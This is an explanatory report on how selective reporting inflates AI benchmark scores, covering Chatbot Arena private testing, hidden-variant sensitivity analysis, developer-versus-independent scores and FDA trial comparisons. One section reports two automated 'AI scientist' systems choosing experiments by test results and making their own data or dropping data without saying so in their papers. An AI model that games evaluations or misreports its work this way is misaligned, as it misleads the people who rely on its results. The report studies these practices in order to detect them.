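| Equally good variants | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
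| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |

On the 200-question benchmark used earlier, the best of eight independent scores would be about 4.6 points too high. The overestimate would be smaller if the variants' random errors were positively correlated.

The top model on a leaderboard is probably overrated even when developers hide no variants. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting a fixed set of models by score favours lucky ones, even if each model takes the test only once. Hidden variants add to this bias, and readers can't correct for their effect because they don't know how many there were.

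### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor submits a prompt to two anonymous models and picks the better response (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). Its operator, LMArena, turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of their matchups.

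*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) investigated how developers were using the Arena before releases. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, they ran a script that collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. The Arena discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings. On the main leaderboard, they identified 64 private models from ten organisations. They attributed 27 of these to Meta, all before its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

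These counts are based on the models' answers about their own identity, which aren't always reliable. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from four or fewer answers each. The true numbers could also be higher, because the search covered only three months and did not identify the owners of 14 private models.

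In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the Arena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the model available to them didn't seem that good. The Arena had ranked a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Asked about this by The Verge before Singh and colleagues published their count, Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants and had tuned this one for chat. LMArena later said it had helped Meta and many other developers with pre-release testing.

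Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had many private variants to choose from and that the Arena let developers publish only the one they preferred. They did not show that Meta chose the variant with the highest score, because they never saw the private variants' scores.

### How much the testing could have gained

Singh and colleagues measured the effect directly by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do overlap, and if they are 95% intervals, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the overlap doesn't refute the argument, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from this chance variation.

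They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models scoring in between. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

The main dispute was over a simulation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects a claim that private testing can add more than 100 points. It says the figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ, and it puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A later version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although its summary of findings still gives 100 points for 10 variants.

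Most of the disagreement disappears once one separates luck from real differences. By Singh and colleagues' formula, a score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical variants would then score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's 11. (Singh and colleagues get 17.7, because they use an approximation that is too high for 50 variants.)

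If the variants' true scores also have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, the best of 50 would score about 47 points above the family's average. About 43 of those points would reflect Arena voters' real preference for that variant, and about 4 would be luck.

LMArena can say that testing helps developers find their best model, and The Decoder quotes its operators as calling this "a positive thing" if it helps models match people's preferences. Singh and colleagues can also say that a developer with 50 attempts has a large advantage over a slightly better rival with only one. If the developer releases a different version from the one that voters ranked, its users may get little of the real gain from testing.

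Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, making Arena data 70% of a small model's fine-tuning data raised its win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts. Its MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is judged by another model, not by human voters. Such training isn't selective reporting, but an outsider who sees only the ranking can't tell which of the two raised a model's position.

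### Recommendations and what has changed

Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation was that the Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and not let developers withdraw any. They also proposed a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time per developer. Their other recommendations concerned how often the site shows each model and how it retires old ones.

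LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It announced that it would explicitly state that developers may test several variants, and that it would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would also label the published model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

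New votes remove the bias only gradually when they are pooled with the old ones. If a developer tests 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each, the winner's score starts about 16 points too high. After another 2,000 votes, its combined score is still about 8 points too high. If LMArena counted only the votes cast after the developer chose a variant, the bias would disappear at once.

The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta. It says that "one provider" tested 27 private variants before making public one that ranked second.

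### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders who see a published lead usually don't know how many variants the developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants it would take for the lead to stop being good evidence. This is similar to psychologist Robert Rosenthal's "file drawer" number, the number of unpublished failures needed to overturn a published finding.

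The outsider starts with the hypothesis that none of the developer's k variants is truly better than a particular rival. The outsider then follows five steps.

1. **Standardise the lead.** Measure all scores in standard errors, and assume that their errors are normal and equally large. Let ρ_w be the correlation between the errors of two variants, and ρ_b the correlation between a variant's error and the rival's. Each variant's lead over the rival has variance 2(1 − ρ_b), so a published lead M becomes z = M / √(2(1 − ρ_b)).

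2. **Find how strongly the leads are correlated.** The correlation between two variants' leads is

   r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b))

Even if all the scores are independent, r is one half, because every lead subtracts the same rival's score. If that score is low by chance, all the variants look better.

3. **Assume the worst case.** The outsider doesn't know the variants' true scores. If none of them beats the rival, a large lead is most likely when all of them exactly equal it, because making any variant worse only reduces its chance of a lucky win.

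4. **Calculate the probability of a lead this large.** In the worst case, the chance that the best of k variants leads by at least z is

   p_k(z) = E[ 1 − Φ( (z − √r H) / √(1 − r) )^k ]

H is the luck that all the leads share, and it follows a standard normal distribution. For a given H, the rest of the luck is independent across leads, so the kth power is the chance that all k leads stay below z. E is the average over H.

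5. **Increase k until the evidence fails.** The largest k that keeps p_k at or below 5% is the number of hidden variants the lead can survive. Repeating this for each possible ρ_w gives what Yang and Chen call a sensitivity curve.

The curve uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because an average could hide an unusual variant. For example, twenty near-copies and one very different model have a high average correlation, but the different model still gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

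### One claim worked through

Yang and Chen applied the method to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. The top model on the first version of the leaderboard led its nearest rival from another organisation by 2.61 standard errors, and ρ_b was 0.567. If the top model's developer tested only that one, a lead this large would occur by chance about 0.45% of the time.

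If any two hidden variants have a correlation of at least 0.56, r is 1 − 0.44/0.866, or 0.49. With 17 variants, p_k is then still just below 5%, but with 27 it is about 7%, and the lead would have to be about 2.73 standard errors to pass. If the correlation were at least 0.69, the lead would pass with 27 variants.

This calculation treats ρ_b and the standard error of the lead as known. An outsider has to estimate both from the published winner, and selection may have favoured a variant with misleading estimates. Allowing for this lowers the numbers considerably:

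| Lowest correlation between variants | Hidden variants survived, inputs known | Hidden variants survived, inputs estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

With estimated inputs, the lead holds up against selection from 27 variants only if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.85. Yang and Chen measured correlations in 12 families of public models on this leaderboard, and every family had at least one pair with a correlation of 0.79 or lower. The claim is therefore doubtful if there were 27 variants, although the models in a private family could be more alike than those in the public ones. The developer may also have tried only one model.

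The method can't settle that question because it assumes the number of variants. A good score could come from one strong model or from the luckiest of many weaker ones, and the published lead would look the same either way. The number matters less the more alike the variants are. If they all gave identical answers, the best of 27 would score the same as a single one, so no one could infer the number of variants from the score.

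A lead that passes the test may still result from selective reporting, because the method assumes that the developer fixed its set of candidates in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer used each benchmark result to design the next variant, as developers often do.

### Which correlation to use

Two fine-tuned versions of the same model usually get the same questions right. In one family of five small Qwen models that Yang and Chen trained, the typical correlation across all questions was 0.90. One might conclude from this that hidden variants hardly matter.

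But the leaderboard doesn't rank models by their accuracy across all questions. It gives each benchmark equal weight, whatever its length, and a short benchmark has more sampling error than a long one. Yang and Chen compared their Qwen models on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Share of the average score's variance | Correlation between variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 91% | 0.40 |
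| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14,042 | 9% | 0.94 |

Pooling all the questions gives a result dominated by MMLU, where the models agree. Most of the chance variation in the ranked score comes from GSM8K, where they disagree, and the correlation of that score is only 0.46. For 27 equally good variants, the bias is about 0.6 standard errors at a correlation of 0.90 and about 1.5 at 0.46.

The right figure also depends on which part of the test is treated as random. The 0.46 comes from treating individual questions as randomly drawn. When Yang and Chen instead treated MMLU's 57 subjects as randomly drawn, so that another version of the test might cover different subjects, the correlation of the ranked score rose to 0.92. The lower figure is the right one for estimating how the models would do on more questions of the same kind.

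The correlation also depends on the training method. Families that Yang and Chen fine-tuned on example answers had typical correlations between 0.42 and 0.58. A family trained on pairs of better and worse answers, a method that changed the original model less, had a typical correlation of 0.81. An outsider who doesn't know how a developer made its variants therefore can't assume with much confidence that their correlation matches one measured on public models.

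### An audit of a whole leaderboard

Yang and Chen examined all 394 leads between neighbouring models from different organisations on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming neither developer had hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

This is not very surprising, because neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to have similar scores. The audit doesn't show whether the top model is better than the hundredth. But it does show that sampling error alone usually makes a one-place lead unreliable, even before considering hidden selection.

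Hidden variants can cast doubt on the few leads that look convincing. With 27 variants and a minimum correlation of 0.56, two of the three significant leads failed the correlation-based test, which couldn't assess the third because that model was too similar to its rival. The third lead was still significant under a simpler correction, which multiplies the p-value by 27 and needs no assumption about correlation. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every form of the test.

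The figure of 27 comes from Meta's testing on the Arena, and nobody has shown that any developer on the Open LLM Leaderboard tried that many variants. Because variants are correlated, 27 of them are equivalent to fewer than 27 independent attempts. With ρ_b at 0.5, they require the same lead as about 19 independent attempts if their correlation is 0.42, and about 5 if it is 0.86.

Variants' scoring errors are less correlated on Chatbot Arena than on a fixed benchmark, because each variant takes part in its own battles. Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the errors of models from the same developer in a public release of 135,632 battles. Each extra hidden variant therefore weakens the evidence from a lead more on Chatbot Arena than on a fixed benchmark. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten in their analysis, but its lead was one standard error, which is too small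 to be significant even without hidden variants.

### Selection by automated research systems

Software can also select results without anyone deciding that it should. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source "AI scientist" systems that use language models to propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. Luo and colleagues invented the test task so that the underlying models wouldn't have seen it in training. The task requires a system to learn hidden rules for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

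Machine learning researchers normally use validation data to choose between experiments and keep the test data for a final check. Both systems instead chose which experiments to report using an internal scoring mechanism that had access to the test results, although neither system trained on the test data. The mechanism systematically favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when their training or validation results were weak. The reported score is therefore the best of several, and it is biased upward in the same way as the best score from several model variants.

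Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems picked the metric that made their method look best, although the order in which the task listed the metrics affected their choice. When the systems had to choose benchmarks, they favoured ones where earlier methods had scored well or took the first few on the list. Both systems sometimes made their own data or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in their papers.

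Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect such problems, including selection after seeing the test results. Given only the finished paper, it classified 51% of cases correctly, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it classified 74% correctly. The study covered two systems from 2025, and a developer's internal tools may work differently. But an automated system can log every experiment it runs, including those it doesn't report, so an auditor with access to complete logs could count the attempts instead of assuming a number.

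## Comparing developers' scores with independent runs

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it themselves and check whether it scores lower than the developer reported. If the developer published its luckiest run, the independent score should be lower on average. However, it is hard to make sure that nothing else changed between the two runs.

### The paired difference

The comparison is cleanest when the evaluator uses the same model, the same questions and the same settings (prompt, temperature, tools and marking rules). The two scores can then differ only because the model answered some questions differently the second time. Let dᵢ be the developer's average score on question i and eᵢ the evaluator's. The difference between the two scores, and its standard error, are

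D = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ − eᵢ)  and  SE(D) = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the n individual differences. A hard question is hard in both runs, so the luck of which questions are in the test cancels out. Developers seldom publish results question by question, but an outsider who can estimate V_runs, the variance between repeated runs, can use

SE(D)² = (V_runs / n) × (1/K_d + 1/K_e)

where K_d and K_e are the numbers of attempts that the developer and the evaluator made at each question.

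SE(D) is about 2.4 points on the 200-question benchmark used earlier, for a model that scores 70%, with one run by the developer and 16 by the evaluator. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give 4.0 points. If a developer published the best of eight runs, its score would be about 3.3 points too high on average. That is only 1.4 times the correct standard error, so checking one model on one small benchmark will usually miss this selection.

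### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, with scores from its own runs. For each developer, Epoch AI used the best-performing model that it had tested itself. The last column below, which is not from Epoch AI, estimates SE(D) assuming the developer attempted each question once.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error | z | Estimated SE(D) |
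|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 2.5 |

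Epoch AI divided each gap between a developer's score and the independent score by the gap's standard error to get a z-score. No p-value was below 0.32, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation seems to be rare.

If anything, the scores look too close. The squares of the eight z-values add up to 3.05, whereas sampling errors of the stated size would give 8 on average. The lower-tail chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Treating each pair of scores as independent samples with equal errors would double the variance of every difference, reducing the total to about 1.5 and the p-value to 0.008. That would look like good evidence that someone had steered the scores towards each other.

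But everyone used the same 198 questions, and most of Epoch AI's standard error comes from the choice of questions. For Llama 4 Maverick, one attempt at each question, with 67% correct, would have a standard error of 3.3 points. Epoch AI's standard error is 2.8 points, and it says it runs most models 16 times on this test. If it did so for Maverick, these figures imply that the run-to-run part of the error is about 1.9 points for a single run. The difference between one run by Meta and Epoch AI's average would then also have a standard error of about 1.9 points.

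Three of the models (Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) have standard errors that match a single attempt at each question. For these, the last column assumes that variation between repeated runs accounts for a third of the variance, as it roughly does for most of the other models. With the standard errors in that column, the squares add up to 5.2 and the p-value is about 0.27, so the scores are no longer suspiciously close.

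The result depends heavily on how many attempts the developers made, which the table doesn't give. If they had all averaged 16 runs, their scores would have almost no run-to-run error, and the total would be about 37, which is far too large to be chance. The same eight pairs of numbers can look too close, about right or too far apart, depending on the number of attempts assumed. A total of 37 wouldn't show selection either, because small differences in settings could produce it.

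For one of the eight scores, Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed, because Mistral had not published a GPQA result of its own. This score is therefore not evidence about self-reporting. Of the eight published scores, it is also the furthest below Epoch AI's own result.

### How much inflation the test could miss

Epoch AI's test has little power to detect differences because it uses the full question-sampling error. To count as significant, a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by 3.9 points for Grok 4 and by 6.3 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. If Meta had published the best of eight runs of Llama 4 Maverick, its score would have been about 2.7 points too high on average, and the test would have detected this about 2% of the time. A paired test would have detected it about one time in six.

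Pooling the models is more informative. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. Using the paired standard errors, the 95% interval for that average is about −0.4 to 2.7 points. The table is therefore good evidence against large, general inflation on this benchmark, but it is compatible both with no inflation and with every developer picking the best of two or three runs.

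Even a clear excess of developers' scores over independent ones need not come from selective reporting, because most faults in an independent set-up lower the score. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and under that rule Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Scores also depend on the interface or host through which an evaluator runs the model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer programming interface, and MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between two interfaces on tau-bench, a test in which a model serves a simulated customer. When Epoch AI tested outside hosts of an OpenAI open-weight model, the setting for how long the model should reason never reached one host, so performance was the same at all three levels of the setting. A developer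 knows how to run its own model and will avoid most of these problems.

Epoch AI has also found a large mismatch on the same benchmark. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. That gap would easily fail Epoch AI's own test, but the model isn't in the table because Anthropic had a better one by then. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but says it couldn't identify the specific cause because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. Its explanation is probably right, though an outsider can't rule out that Anthropic chose favourable settings.

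### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an independent one concerns o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had developed with OpenAI's funding. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that other models all scored below 2%, while o3 could "get over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let the model do an unusual amount of computation on each problem. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI's own test of the released model, published on 18 April 2025, produced a score close to 10%.

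A gap of 15 points is too large to be due to chance. Given the numbers of problems, it is about four standard errors, even treating the two scores as independent. But three things had changed, so the comparison was not paired.

OpenAI's higher figure came from the settings that used the most compute. Its December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched what Epoch AI later found. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists extra compute and a more powerful internal scaffold among the possible reasons for the difference.

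**The model.** OpenAI tested a pre-release version of o3 in December. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had since made the model cheaper to run and "more useful in general", and that the released version might therefore perform differently from the one in the demonstration. Tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning benchmark, give this some outside support. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse on those tests than the December preview.

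OpenAI used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, and Epoch AI used a set of 290 from February 2025. This difference can't fully explain the gap between their scores if the larger set still contained the older 180 problems. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 solved, and even if all 29 were among the older problems, the score on those would be only 16%.

OpenAI had published both the high and the low figure but chose to announce the higher one. Anyone who took 25% as the score of the model later sold to the public overestimated it by a factor of two and a half. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, quotes Epoch AI's Glazer, who believed OpenAI's December score was legitimate but wrote that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete". That evaluation, run in April, didn't test whether the December figure was accurate, because it used a different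 version of the model and a different set of problems.

OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model had a similar gap. OpenAI reported a score of 32%, and *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's explanation for its own different result. Epoch AI again listed the scaffold, the computation and the problem set, and said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

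In September 2026, a single evaluator published two very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark and explained why. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (another word for scaffolds). In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

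| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affects the score far more than the effort does. An outsider who checked OpenAI's claim of 99.9% in the Standard harness would find a shortfall of 37 points and might suspect misreporting, but would find no shortfall in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize says it will publish both results on its leaderboard and label them.

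The label saying which harness produced a score is easily lost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, leads with a score of 99.9% and explains in a footnote that the company used its own harness, which changes two settings to better match real-world use. Its results table puts that score next to 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and many outlets, including The Next Web, repeated the comparison without saying so. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

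The announcement also discloses that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI's rule is to report the best of several results. This rule reduces accuracy little here, since the best Provider Adapter score is only 1.6 points above the average of the six. Fortune (2026) reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, and that a company spokesperson called such adjustments normal because OpenAI always verifies its evaluations before publication. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the final figure matches its result at high effort. OpenAI may have replaced the first with the second to follow its rule, but nothing in the published record confirms this.

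Rivals' scores changed as well. Fortune found that the announcement gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% shortly after publication, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. The first figure matches OpenAI's table for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI has made two of that tier's 43 problems public, and on the remaining 41 the three scores would correspond to 36, 32 and 34 problems solved. These changes are within sampling error for so small a test, but because of them an outsider who wants to compare a developer's figures with an independent run has to keep a dated copy of the announcement.

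### One prompt among forty

When a developer doesn't say how it chose its settings, an outsider can run the model under many reasonable ones and see where the published score falls among the results. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, did this for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search, sort or compare texts by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction describing the task. The main public leaderboard, MTEB, tests each model with one instruction per task, which the developer may supply.

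Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six open-weight models on 11 English tasks. Three language models each wrote 15 instructions for every task, and after removing near-duplicates the researchers had 38 to 45 per task. They ran every model with every instruction and compared the scores with those on MTEB. The choice of instruction could change a score substantially, as when one model classifying Amazon reviews scored 0.958 with its best instruction and 0.808 with its worst.

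If a developer picked its instruction without looking at the scores, from the same range the researchers used, its published score would be above the median half the time. Picking the best of two instructions would raise that to 75%, and the best of four to 94%. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that most of the models had published scores above the median more often than not, and they call this *prompt inflation*. They compare it to p-hacking but say it needn't be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the instruction that worked best during development.

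There were also clear cases of the opposite. The published scores for three models in the BGE family were near the bottom of the range on several tasks, and occasionally far below it. The developers were evidently not choosing instructions by score, because they kept the default "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages" even for tasks such as judging the sentiment of tweets.

A score can also be above the median without selective reporting. Developers often train an embedding model with particular instructions, so the model should score higher with those than with someone else's paraphrase. The evidence for each model is also limited, because there are only 11 tasks. Without selection, a model would score above the median on at least eight of them about 11% of the time, so convincing evidence requires at least nine. All six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.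 One researcher checked a sample of 100 instructions and accepted all of them, and instructions written by people gave largely similar scores in a test on the BGE models.

Rankings changed moderately when only one developer optimised its instructions. When the largest BGE model used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could lift any of the six models to the top only by also giving its rivals their worst instructions. A developer can do that when it runs its rivals' models for its own announcement, but not on a leaderboard where others submit their own settings.

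### How many results have a second source

All these comparisons need a second set of results, and few models have one. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them. Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for just 180 pairs, under 0.4% of the total.

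The single source is often not the developer. Reuel and colleagues drew heavily on public leaderboards, and only the developer had reported 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks (where the model carries out tasks in many steps), 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The figure of 98.2% therefore means that a reader can almost never compare two sources, not that nearly all results are unchecked claims by developers. Where a reader can compare them, the developer has usually left out settings needed for a fair comparison.

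When several sources report results, they often disagree, but how often depends on what one counts. Reuel and colleagues flagged a difference of more than 5% in 7.2% of the combinations that several parties had reported, and in 94 of 181 groups of results where different organisations had used the same measure. That threshold ignores sampling error. If it means five percentage points, two honestly reported single runs of a model with 70% accuracy on the same 200 questions would differ by more than the threshold about 12% of the time. On a benchmark with 16,000 questions, a developer could inflate its score by several standard errors and stay well below the threshold.

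Developers could supply a second source themselves by publishing an outside evaluation with the model. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) found a third-party evaluation in eight of 40 randomly sampled technical reports on open-weight models. Language models did the coding and no person has checked it, though the two main coders agreed on this item for 93% of the reports. The count is also generous because it includes the Mistral 7B report, which mentions an independent evaluation by human judges, not a rerun of its benchmarks. Developers can also choose which outside evaluations to report, just as they can with their own.

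## Finding the results that were left out

Independent evaluators may be able to reproduce every score in an announcement even if the developer left out its worst results. A benchmark may be missing because the developer never ran it or because it withheld the score. The developer may also have retired the benchmark because models had reached the top of the scale or because the questions turned out to be faulty.

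Some evidence can help distinguish these explanations. If a benchmark came out after the model, the developer can't have withheld the score at launch. Nobody would run an image test on a model that reads only text. If the missing score appears in the system card, the developer did run the test. If it appears in the next model's announcement as a result for the old model, the developer may have run the test only later. A developer that retires a benchmark normally drops it for all its models at once and gives a reason that others can check. If the developer says nothing, any of the explanations could be true.

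The best evidence is a complete list of what was run, held by someone other than the developer. Medicine has one for new drugs.

### The drug regulator's files

To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its phase II and III trials (the later rounds of testing on patients) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts, so a company can't hide the trial or change its main outcome afterwards. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials:

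| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

31% of the trials never appeared in a journal. A doctor who read all the published articles would have found 94% of the trials positive, whereas the FDA judged only 51% positive. The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the exaggeration for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

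The results of the missing trials suggest selection, which their number alone wouldn't prove. If results had made no difference to publication, about 12 of the 23 unpublished trials would have been positive, but only one was. A chi-square test on these counts gives a p-value below one in ten million. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell, however, whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them.

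This selection was hard to detect from the published results alone. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* includes funnel plots of those results, and on visual inspection none suggests that smaller trials reported larger benefits. It also reports that the share of unpublished trials ranged from 0% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion.

All of fluoxetine's trials had been published, but it still looked about 11% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files, so the exaggeration must have come from how the articles reported the trials. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 trials, including these 74, and finds ten negative trials that were published as positive. Their articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one, and nobody could have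 established this without the FDA's reviews. A list for AI evaluations would therefore need to include the planned settings and marking rules as well as the names of the benchmarks.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials had been published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven had been published as negative and six had not been published. The other two appeared only in a joint article, which reported a significant benefit after its authors changed the method for handling patients who dropped out.

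The newer drugs' effects were exaggerated by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older ones, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They think trial registers and disclosure laws probably helped, but say reporting might have improved anyway.

### Partial lists for AI benchmarks

Outsiders have no equivalent list for AI evaluations, but they can assemble partial substitutes, starting with the benchmarks that a developer reported for its previous model. The developer already has the software to run them and an earlier score for comparison, so it should be able to test the new model easily, and a missing score needs more explanation than usual.

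Rivals' announcements are another source of benchmarks to look for, since they show that a benchmark is still in use and that a company can run it on a current model. Chan used a rival's benchmark list this way when he compared OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement with Anthropic's for Claude 3 Opus. But a developer may never have set up a rival's favourite test, so a missing result is weaker evidence of selective reporting.

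Neither list shows how the model would have scored on the omitted benchmarks. An outsider needs independent results to find out, and some organisations test models on benchmarks whether or not the developers report them. For example, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives scores for frontier models on a set of programming problems. CAIS checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4.

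In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the launch announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, a dataset they call Benchmarking-Cultures-25. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, for a total of 231 different benchmarks. Of those, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements they analysed. With so little overlap, it is normal for a developer to leave out a benchmark that a rival used.

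Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it described it that way. Others presented it as a test of something else, such as reasoning. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices".

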